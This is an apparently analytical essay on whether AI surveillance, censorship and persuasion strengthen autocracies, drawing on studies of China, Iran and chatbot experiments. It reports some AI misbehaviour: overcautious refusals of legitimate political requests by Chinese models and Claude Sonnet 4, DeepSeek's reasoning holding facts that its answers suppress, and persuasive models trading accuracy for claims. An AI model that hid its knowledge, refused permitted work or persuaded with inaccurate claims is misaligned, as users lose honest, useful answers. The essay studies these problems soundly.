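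Video takes far more storage than text. A day of one person's speech takes up about 100 kilobytes as text. A street camera recording at two megabits per second produces more than 20 gigabytes a day, about 200,000 times as much. Software can reduce the storage needed by saving only faces, license plates and times, but then nobody can go back and look for something the software ignored.

Somebody also has to act on the results, and this part of the Stasi's work has hardly become cheaper. A model can flag a message for a fraction of a cent, but two police officers may spend half a day finding and questioning the person who wrote it, or may decide not to pursue it.

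Minxin Pei, a political scientist, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Chinese Communist Party controls society mainly through organized networks of people. Police keep lists of people they consider risky, such as persistent petitioners and members of banned religious groups, and assign officers and informants to watch them. Employers, universities and neighborhood committees help. The party built this system before it had facial recognition cameras, and Pei thinks technology has strengthened it without replacing it. Using figures that some local governments disclosed, he estimates that about 1 percent of the population, or more than ten million people, act as informants. That is close to the Stasi's ratio of one informant for every 87 people. Informants can also report private conversations that no device records.

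Hiring in Xinjiang also suggests that surveillance software has not simply replaced police. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy toward minorities, counted about 90,000 advertisements for security jobs there in the year to July 2017, while the police were also building their data platform. The hiring may have been partly temporary, because a new system takes more work to set up than to run. Still, if software were simply replacing police, Xinjiang should have been one of the first places to need fewer of them.

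### Where Chinese police bought facial recognition

The most direct evidence on whether AI surveillance prevents unrest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They combined several sets of records:

- 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. These came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world, and they include demands and threats as well as protests.
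- 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The researchers matched these with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies.
- Daily readings from 260 weather stations.

In 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang signed a contract for a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people, about as many as live in the whole province.

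Local police bought more facial recognition AI and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area the size of a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread in the data, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

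This makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. If police buy AI where they expect trouble, a simple comparison will make AI look as if it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather as a source of chance variation in unrest. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether a prefecture had unrest too. A statistical procedure chose the useful combinations from 18 weather measurements, which left the researchers less room to pick the ones that suited them. They then tested whether weather that favored protest led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

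A one-standard-deviation larger stock of police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by a quarter. Where police had bought more of both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by half, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside public security did not reduce the effect either, which makes it less likely that the police result simply reflected well-run local government.

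These results describe how strongly unrest responded to the weather, so they do not mean that AI prevented a quarter or half of all protests. In average weather, the same estimates show almost no difference in unrest between places with more and less police AI (0.008 standard deviations). Places with more AI and cameras together had more unrest in average weather, probably because police bought the most where unrest was growing. Facial recognition therefore seems to have limited surges in unrest, but the study cannot show how much it reduced the total. The main estimate is also imprecise. In two of its four versions, the result for AI alone narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

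A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires did desk work rather than patrols. This supports Feldstein's claim that AI saves on security forces, but the departments were still hiring.

In the two years after their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, AI companies also produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half were for commercial customers. The increase may be partly because police contracts give companies access to large amounts of government data. Beraja and colleagues call this cycle, in which repression funds innovation and innovation improves repression, an "AI-tocracy". The cycle weakens the argument that open societies are bound to lead in AI, but only for technologies that a repressive government wants to buy. Democratic governments also finance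 innovation through contracts, as the US military's research agency DARPA did with the internet.

In a footnote, the researchers say they do not interpret their findings as showing that China's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". Beraja made a stronger claim in MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, saying the results suggest that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest".

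The study is also limited to facial recognition in one country, which already had an unusually large police and informant network, so the same software might achieve less elsewhere. Its unrest data come from news reports and end in 2020, before language models could read messages at scale. The researchers argue that Chinese censors usually leave local unrest alone, and they found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. But police forces with more AI may also be better at stopping news of a protest from getting out, which would make unrest seem to fall even where it had not.

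### Counting protests under censorship

Other counts of protest in China are much higher. Freedom House, an American organization that tracks political freedom, runs the *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which collects reports from news outlets, civil society groups and Chinese social media, partly with machine learning. The Washington Times (2022) reported its first count, 668 events between June and September 2022, 95 percent of them offline. The monitor recorded 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025. The 2025 total is more than half of what GDELT recorded in seven years, although GDELT also counts demands and threats. Both totals are probably far too low. China's police ministry reported 87,000 "public order disturbances" in 2005, a figure that covered a much wider range of incidents, and then stopped publishing the number.

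This fits Carrozza and her coauthors' point that protests kept rising as Chinese surveillance improved. The rise does not refute *AI-tocracy*, which compares places within China and provides little evidence about the national trend. China's property crisis left many construction workers unpaid and many homebuyers with unfinished apartments, and there might have been even more protests without AI surveillance. But the rise shows that surveillance did not make people too afraid to protest about wages and housing.

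The count then fell. Freedom House recorded 846 events in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier. In *中國「異見」遍地開花！*, the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reported 948 events in the third quarter, down 33 percent from a year earlier. Freedom House thinks censorship likely caused much of the second-quarter fall, which weakens the case for crediting better surveillance. On February 12, China's internet regulator announced a campaign against content that "incites negative feelings". By a preliminary estimate, protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half between March and June compared with the year before the campaign. Censorship was already heavy. When Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests from the second half of 2025, censors or users had removed two-thirds of them. Posts that showed police detaining or beating protesters were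 among the most likely to disappear.

This makes such counts an unreliable measure of whether surveillance prevents unrest, because hiding protests lowers the count just as preventing them does. Hiding protests also gives the regime some of the same benefits as preventing them. People in the next city cannot copy a protest they never hear about, and the studies of phones and the Russian social network VK suggest that this kind of communication matters a great deal.

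Most of the protests do not challenge the regime. In the second quarter of 2026, homeowners led 36 percent, often over property managers' fees, and workers led 24 percent. In the third quarter, according to 吳, workers led 44 percent, and more than half of those were by construction workers. An autocrat can tolerate many such protests, and may even learn from them which local officials to replace.

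Some protests grow quickly, however. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests since 2024 that began with harm to a child or another vulnerable victim. In Chongqing in June 2026, residents protested after activists found evidence that a man had adopted cats and dogs to torture them. Police detained some protesters on the first day, which drew more people, and a crackdown ended the protest on the fourth day. In Jiangyou in August 2025, hundreds of people protested over the bullying of a teenage girl. After police cracked down, thousands gathered that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". Surveillance that searches for organizers would have found little before the news broke, because hardly anyone was organizing yet.

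China's largest protests of recent years threatened the government's "zero-Covid" policy. In November 2022, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper against nearly three years of lockdowns, and some made political demands. The country's surveillance system, already one of the most extensive in the world, did not stop crowds from gathering. Within weeks, the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions, and police detained or pressured some of the protesters. Surveillance probably helps more with finding people after a protest than with preventing one. It may still deter later protests, since people who expect a visit from the police may stay home.

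From 2022, Iran's government used AI street cameras to find women who broke the dress code, but millions of people still protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Security forces put down the protests by shooting, and the death toll may have passed 30,000.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian offer an explanation for why such systems miss so much. Any software that predicts dissent gives each person something like a risk score, and the government has to choose a cutoff. If the cutoff is low, the software flags many innocent people, but raising it means missing real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the calibration dilemma.

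False alarms are a serious problem because opponents are rare. Suppose that China has one billion adults and that 100,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are organizing against the government. Software that caught 99 percent of organizers and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else would wrongly flag about 10 million people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flagged would be organizers. The table shows how the results change with other assumptions.

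| System | Organizers caught | Organizers missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99,000 | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 1% |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 90,000 | 10,000 | 99,990 | 47% |
| First system, then an independent check with 90% detection and 1% false alarms | 89,100 | 10,900 | 99,990 | 47% |
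| First system, used only on a million people among whom 1 in 100 is an organizer | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |

The share of flagged people who are organizers is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, and p the share of all people who are organizers. When p is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on f. For more than half of the flagged people to be organizers, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.01 percent.

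Anastasopoulos and Lian use China's Covid policy to illustrate the political damage errors can cause. A "health code" on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine someone to home. Codes sometimes turned red by mistake, and people had no workable way to appeal. In Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from traveling to protest about frozen deposits. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that anger over such controls helped cause that November's protests, and that the government then suddenly loosened its strict policy, a swing they call "threshold whiplash".

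This example is weaker evidence than the arithmetic because the health codes were meant to detect infection rather than dissent, and people were protesting the lockdowns themselves. They might have protested even if every code had been correct.

### Would better AI solve it?

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", but an autocrat does not need a perfect one. They also think that better AI can only redistribute errors, but the second and third rows of the table show that a better model or a second check can turn a useless list into one where almost half the names are correct. Another independent check of the same quality would raise that share to nearly 99 percent, though the list would miss about 20,000 organizers.

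Checking flagged people a second time is also cheap. A person's speech over a year comes to about 7.3 million tokens, which a strong model could read for about $37 at $5 per million tokens. Reviewing all 10 million flagged people this way would cost less than $400 million. The Stasi would have needed a huge number of analysts to do the same job.

But the improvement depends on the checks making different mistakes. A second model that reads the same messages will often be misled by the same joke, and a journalist or a talkative union member may look like an organizer in every record the state has. Suppose one in ten of the wrongly flagged people looks like an organizer to every check. About a million innocent people would then stay on the list, and at most 9 percent of the people on it would be organizers, however many checks the police ran. The value of cheap AI checks depends on this fraction,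 which nobody outside the security services knows.

People also adapt to surveillance by using code words, leaving their phones at home or talking in person, so a model trained on dissidents' past behavior may miss new dissidents. However, an organizer who avoids phones and social media is harder to find but also reaches fewer people.

Police can make the system's alerts more accurate by scanning only a higher-risk group. If one person in a hundred in that group is an organizer, half the people flagged by even the first system in the table will be organizers. The lists of risky people that Pei describes narrow the search in this way, and informants help decide who goes on them, so the government's existing organization makes the software more useful. But as Farrell and his coauthors warned, software used this way mainly finds the kinds of opponents that police already suspect.

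A false alarm also wastes little police time if the response is mild. Deleting a post or slowing someone's internet connection needs no officer. Even house calls may be feasible. If a pair of officers could make two visits a day, checking 10 million people once would occupy about 40,000 of China's roughly two million police for a year. Checking them every month would take almost half a million, so an occasional sweep would be much easier to staff than constant supervision.

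In Xinjiang, the state accepted the errors. A police bulletin from June 2017, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, reported that the region's data platform had flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week in southern Xinjiang. Police sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps, and detained 706 on criminal charges. The simple rules that Sania and colleagues found behind these choices did not have to be accurate, because the government was willing to lock up innocent people from a minority that could not punish it politically.

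The dilemma is therefore strongest where a regime needs the people it might wrongly accuse. Beijing could not treat Shanghai's homeowners as it treats the Uyghurs in Xinjiang without risking the economy and the support of the middle class. The dilemma is weaker when the regime targets a small, isolated group, and it would probably weaken everywhere if the economy came to depend less on people's work, as Harari fears.

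Surveillance does not have to be accurate to deter people. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after a prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* quotes Anastasopoulos as saying that the real power of AI for autocrats "often lies in the perception that the system sees everything". Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. That seems plausible for a camera that a mask can fool, but it is less clear for software that reads private messages, because most people would never learn what it had missed.

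### What data would settle it

Nobody can yet show how much unrest AI surveillance prevents, and more studies based on news reports and social media will not be enough while censors control both. Researchers would need records that governments rarely release:

- **Police counts of incidents.** These would include protests that never reached the internet. A leaked set covering a few provinces over several years would show whether protests really fell in 2026 or only disappeared from Douyin.
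- **The dates on which systems began working.** *AI-tocracy* uses the dates of contracts, but a police force may take years to connect its cameras, as Russia's experience shows. If cities switched on similar systems at different times for reasons unrelated to unrest, researchers could compare them much more directly.
- **Logs of alerts.** They would show how many people the software flagged, how many the police visited, and how many turned out to be organizing anything. The calibration dilemma is mostly arithmetic until someone knows the real false-alarm rate and how often different checks make the same mistake.
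- **The same information from countries without China's informants.** Several governments have bought Chinese equipment, and their results would show how much of the effect comes from the software and how much from the organization around it.

If incidents recorded by the police fell sharply after a surveillance system went live, in cities with similar numbers of unpaid workers and unfinished apartments, the case that AI favors autocracies would be much stronger. If the system's alerts mostly named people already on police lists, Pei would be right that the technology mainly strengthens the control that people already provide.

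## What AI tells rulers and what it tells citizens

A government can have a file on every organizer and still misjudge how many people would join them. Harari and Farrell disagree about whether AI can solve this problem. Citizens have an information problem too. Millions of them now ask chatbots questions, and the answers may depend on which governments shaped the chatbots' training text.

### What fear does to a censor's AI

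The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression spoils the data AI needs to repress people well. Frightened citizens avoid political subjects or write what they think is safe, so AI trained on their posts learns little about real opposition. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem", and he tested it on software that picks out social media posts for censorship.

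Yang needed posts by people who were not yet afraid to discuss a subject, so he used 10 million Chinese posts from the start of the Covid pandemic, before companies had to censor certain pandemic topics (Pluralistic, *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*). He scored them with a model that a real Chinese social media company uses to judge political sensitivity (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). He then simulated two effects of fear: self-censorship, when people do not post what they think, and preference falsification, when they post something they do not believe. By increasing both, he could see how well AI would work in an increasingly repressive country.

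The AI became less accurate as repression increased. It did worst in a simulated crisis, when censors most need it to work and people, no longer hiding their views, use language that was missing from its training data.

Collecting more posts of the same kind barely helped. Suppose 10,000 posts in every million would attack the local government if everyone wrote freely, and fear removes 95 percent of them. The 500 that remain are probably the mildest. Ten times as many posts would contain 5,000 mild complaints, but the software would still have few examples of what people write when they are furious.

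Adding posts that Chinese users had written on Twitter, outside the censored internet, helped much more. Yang found that these posts improved the AI's accuracy significantly, though it still did far worse than AI trained on uncensored posts from China. Farrell infers that autocracies depend on freer countries for accurate information.

Because Yang simulated the repression, the size of the drop depends on how much fear he assumed. He also treats one company's scores as the correct answers, though that company's model may have blind spots. Most importantly, the experiment tests how well AI helps a censor recognize dangerous posts, which is easier than telling a ruler whether people support him.

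### Models that have read the uncensored world

Chinese censors still rely on human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that foreign data cannot replace these reviewers. He writes that the puns and slang people in China use to talk about politics rarely appear on Western platforms, and that foreign workers hired to label them would often miss the meaning. He advises Chinese people who post abroad to write plainly, so that censors cannot learn the puns and slang from their posts.

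Law is hopeful because he claims that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read", but one of his own examples suggests that censors can catch up with new ideas quickly. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Discussion of the subject spiked on Chinese social media before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user reported that a private joke about immortality never reached the colleague he sent it to, though no censor could have trained software on jokes about that conversation in advance.

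Large language models should shorten the delay further. Yang's AI learned from posts that its owner supplied, whereas a general-purpose model has already been trained on much of the public internet, including Chinese writing published abroad. Someone still has to notice a new symbol, such as the blank paper that protesters hold up, but a censor can then instruct the model to look for it without first collecting thousands of examples.

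Chinese companies restrict their models' output, but evidence from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, suggests that the state could still get information withheld from the public. *Information suppression in large language models* compares the model's step-by-step reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. The reasoning often included sensitive material that the final answer omitted or reworded. The model had learned the forbidden facts as well as not to repeat them, so a security service that controlled it could presumably extract them.

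Censored models can still frustrate the people who use them. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex interviewed two scholars of Chinese censorship, Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan. Roberts said that DeepSeek sometimes refused to analyze Chinese legal documents or got them wrong. Pan was using it to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the whole conversation vanished, including the ticket prices. She does not know how often censorship interrupts ordinary work like this. Officials would have the same trouble only if they had to rely on the public version.

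Nobody has published a repeat of Yang's experiment using a current general-purpose model. If the reasoning above is right, the authoritarian data problem will matter much less to censors than it did in 2023.

### Opinions that nobody writes down

Training on the world's text teaches a model how discontented people talk, but the model needs honest evidence from Henan to estimate how many people there are discontented this month. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, which reports an experiment in Kazakhstan, found that monitoring discourages political speech. Its title indicates that the informed fall silent, and theirs are probably the opinions a government would most like to read.

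Private messages reveal more than public posts only while people think they are private. The WeChat user whose joke disappeared has reason to be careful in private messages too. Amodei expects AI to detect unspoken dissent, which might work for individuals the state already watches closely, but nobody has shown that it can measure the mood of a whole population.

Even a poor estimate of his popularity could help a ruler whose opponents have none. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of the old claim that repression makes an autocrat less secure by hiding discontent. In the model, heavy repression leaves his popularity unclear to the opposition as well as to him. Ceaușescu did not know how many Romanians hated him, and for years Romanians did not know either. AI that informed only the ruler would give him an advantage over the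 opposition.

The economist David Yang, who helped run the Beijing experiment on bypassing censorship, argues in *China* (2024) that the Chinese government had become much better informed before today's AI. In his account, older autocracies relied on coercion and learned little, while China used economic incentives, an advanced bureaucracy and technology to manage in a "high-information environment". He thinks China could slip back and use its technology mainly for control as growth slows.

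AI probably helps rulers most when officials lie about something visible. A camera can reveal a flooded town or an idle factory that a governor left out of his report, but not whether the people on camera would defend the government. The people who run the system can also filter what the ruler sees.

### Can AI plan an economy?

Central planning is the most ambitious way a ruler could use information. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. People never write down much of this knowledge. Prices let them act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it.

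Big data enthusiasts reply that phones, payments and sensors now record much of what Hayek thought no planner could gather. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig give a more careful version of the argument in "AI's Use of Knowledge in Society" (2025). They expect AI to centralize decisions to the extent that it turns local know-how into data others can use and lets a central office process far more of that data.

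Those conditions suit a retail chain better than a country. The chain's sales records are accurate because customers spend their own money and gain nothing by misleading the head office, whereas Soviet factory managers had strong reasons to mislead planners. A planner who abolished markets would also lose the records of real choices that showed what people wanted. The censors in Eddie Yang's work have the same problem, because their control reduces the evidence they need to censor well. AI may therefore help a state like China direct a largely market economy, but do much less for a state that tries to replace markets.

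### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Amodei fears that AI could persuade most of a population to adopt its owner's views. The largest experiments so far found real but much smaller effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers compared participants' agreement with that position, rated on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

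The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised average agreement by almost 12 points in conversations that typically lasted about nine minutes. In one of the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. They also measured what makes a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
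|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message written by AI | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Letting a second model pick the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

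The last row does not support the common fear of propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. The computing row suggests that a state with the biggest model would have only a modest advantage. When a second model picked its replies, a small open model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Both a poor dictatorship and an opposition party could afford that setup.

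Models persuaded people mainly by filling their replies with claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In a democracy, journalists and rival parties can expose the false claims, but an autocracy can censor these critics.

Changing what people do may not require changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which AI conversations raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. The petitions' subjects included democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. The kinds of conversation that most changed opinions were not the ones that most increased signing. In Russia, the social network VK also brought people into the streets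 without turning them against the government. An AI might likewise talk angry people out of attending a protest without making them any less angry.

All of these participants were in paid studies, and the petition researchers warn that such engagement may be hard to produce at scale elsewhere. Pan doubts that the effects will carry over to real elections because, she told Truex, people's attention is limited and rival candidates will all be using the same tools. Her argument depends on competition, and a government that blocks foreign models and licenses domestic ones faces much less of it.

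An experiment in China, using short videos instead of AI, suggests how much that control matters. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people videos about a proposed Public Security Law. Nationalist videos reduced the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, a fall of 42 percent. Critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. Criticism was at least as persuasive as propaganda when people saw it, so the government's advantage lies in deciding what they see. Its propaganda also hurts the government by making people less willing to tell it what is wrong with the law.

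### What Chinese chatbots leave out

China has extended its censorship to chatbots. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 services had registered by November 2025.

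Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, even excluding refusals.

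Wrong answers may do more harm than refusals, because users can at least infer from a refusal that a subject is sensitive. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall.

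Pan and Xu tested other explanations. Whether a question was in English or Chinese mattered much less than the country where the company had built the model, so the difference probably didn't come only from Chinese-language training data. The gap also shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, where the Chinese models should still have done badly if they were simply weaker. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test released before the rules took effect, refused far less often than the others.

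That last comparison is based on only one model, and three of the four Chinese models date from 2023. Pan and Xu also caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the censorship. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies were following the rules.

Chinese companies also release models for anyone to download, and these partly escape state control. The China Media Project notes that a downloaded copy cannot receive the updated lists of sensitive keywords that the online version gets. The copy keeps any censorship its developers trained into it, but censors cannot update it to cover later scandals.

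### State media inside American models

Governments can influence foreign chatbots without regulating them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in *State media control influences large language models*. Eddie Yang was one of its two lead authors and Roberts was also on the team, so much of the evidence about both rulers and citizens comes from the same small group of researchers.

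In a public collection of web text that developers use for training, more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of those in Chinese, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

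Commercial models also seem to have learned from state media. When given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it correctly 3 to almost 10 percent of the time.

Next, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model whose original training included relatively little Chinese. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. The original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

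Companies do not reveal how they train their models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the same effect from outside. They put identical questions about China's politics to commercial models in Chinese and in English and compared the answers:

| Model | Chinese answer more favorable to China's government |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

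If language made no difference, each figure would be about 50 percent. Each company's larger model was further from 50 percent than its smaller one. Human raters who saw translated pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, without knowing the original languages, chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75 percent of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose each answer about equally often.

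The pattern also appeared across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favored its rulers when answering in that language rather than in English. The study's models were out of date by the time it was published, so the researchers repeated the test with newer ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in GPT-5.5.

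These percentages show which answer was more favorable but not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a falsehood. People who write freely in Chinese may also think better of China's government than people who write in English. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because in the training experiment scripted news shifted the model's answers more than ordinary Chinese text did. But the model was small, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the experiment reproduces what happens in a large one. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence these models. They expect governments to try, though, and Roberts told Truex that Russia has already been putting up websites for that purpose.

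American companies sometimes add restrictions of their own. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models, one of them Chinese, to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about five freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, but fulfilled every request for one about Donald Trump or King Charles. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused no requests, so a company can evidently avoid this kind of censorship if it chooses to.

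### Who gains from shared models

*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes how text from democracies makes autocrats' censorship more accurate, while autocrats' censorship and propaganda affect models built in democracies. The Journal of Democracy summarizes the paper's conclusion as an advantage for autocracies.

For China, that seems right. Its censors can use whatever people write in freer countries, and since 2023 the government has blocked its own citizens from ChatGPT. Democracies could hardly stop the outward flow without closing their own internet, but they could limit the inward flow, because companies can check their training data and compare their models' answers across languages.

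The effect on people in democracies is probably small so far, because it is strongest in the languages of countries with controlled media. An American who asks about Xi in English gets a less favorable answer than someone who asks in Chinese. But the audits mostly use English as the baseline, so they would miss a bias that had reached English as well. Chinese-speaking communities in the United States, Canada or Australia are more exposed, and may not know that an American chatbot they trust is repeating Chinese government messaging.

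An American chatbot would still inform people in China better than a Chinese one would. GPT-4o's answers may be kinder to the government in Chinese than in English, but it refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. The main obstacle is access. The second is lack of interest, which many of the students in the Beijing experiment showed. A chatbot might reduce the second obstacle, because someone using it for homework could also ask about Liu Xiaobo without ever having looked for a foreign newspaper.

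Most electoral autocracies cannot build a leading model, so their citizens are likely to use American or Chinese ones. Where the government dominates television, a foreign chatbot could be an independent source of information, as mobile internet was. The benefit would be smaller if the model had learned mostly from that government's media, or if its developer made it refuse requests that local law forbids. It should be larger where people share a language with freer countries. A model answering a Venezuelan in Spanish can draw on newspapers from Madrid and Bogotá, whereas one answering in Turkmen has almost nothing to draw on except what the regime allows.

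Chinese models could spread Beijing's censorship to the same countries, because the best freely downloadable model is Chinese. But that censorship mainly protects China's rulers, so a Chinese model may readily help a journalist in Kampala investigate her own president.

### What would settle each half

Researchers could test the half about censors by repeating Yang's experiment with a current language model and posts from a real crisis. Archives outside China hold many posts from the November 2022 protests that censors later removed. The researchers would need a model whose training data ended before the protests. If it recognized talk of blank paper as dangerous after one sentence of instruction, repression would no longer do much to keep censors from recognizing dissent.

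Finding out whether AI can measure public opinion would require a different test. Survey researchers can protect people who are afraid to answer by giving them a list of statements and asking only how many they agree with. By randomly adding a statement of support for the government to some of the lists, they can estimate how many people support it. AI could estimate the same thing from posts, messages and purchases. If the two estimates matched in each province, and kept matching when support changed quickly, Harari would be right that AI can give a dictator much of the information that a democracy gets from elections and a free press. If they matched only in calm periods, rulers would still be surprised by sudden changes in support.

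Evidence is missing on how months of ordinary chatbot use affect citizens of an autocracy. Researchers could model a study on Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing, randomly giving some people an uncensored chatbot and others a domestic one, without mentioning politics. They could later compare what each group knew, how much they trusted the government and whether they voted or protested. A second experiment could let people talk with AIs arguing each side of an issue. If the opposing arguments canceled out, AI persuasion would be a danger mainly where one government or company controls the models that people can use. If the better-funded side still persuaded more people, established democracies would have reason to worry too.

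## Whether rulers would still need people

A ruler who can identify all his opponents still needs people to act against them. Police make the arrests, officials run the ministries, soldiers control the streets as a last resort, and workers and taxpayers fund them all. Any of these people can refuse. Amodei's fear that AI would remove the human limits on repression assumes that such refusals have mattered in the past. Refusals have mattered, though less reliably than the best-known cases suggest.

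### When enforcers refuse

On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, past some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen. East Germany's leaders had publicly supported China's massacre of protesters that June, and many marchers expected the same. Hospitals had set aside extra blood. *The Collapse* (2014), by the historian Mary Elise Sarotte, describes how Helmut Hackenberg, the local party official in charge, telephoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions. Krenz promised to call back, but while Hackenberg waited, he pulled his men back on his own authority. Krenz called back with his approval after the march had passed, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

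In August 1991, the head of the KGB, the defense minister and other senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, refused, and several generals also balked. The coup collapsed on its third day.

Governments can get around soldiers who refuse orders. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. He went to prison for five years, and his army entered the city under other officers, alongside units from distant provinces. Iran's rulers did something similar in January 2026 when, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, they used live ammunition and also deployed foreign Shia militias, whose members had no neighbors among the protesters.

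The essay *Liberty by Design* argues that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even if ordered to. The crackdowns in Beijing and Iran suggest this may not matter much, because a government needs only enough soldiers who are willing to fire.

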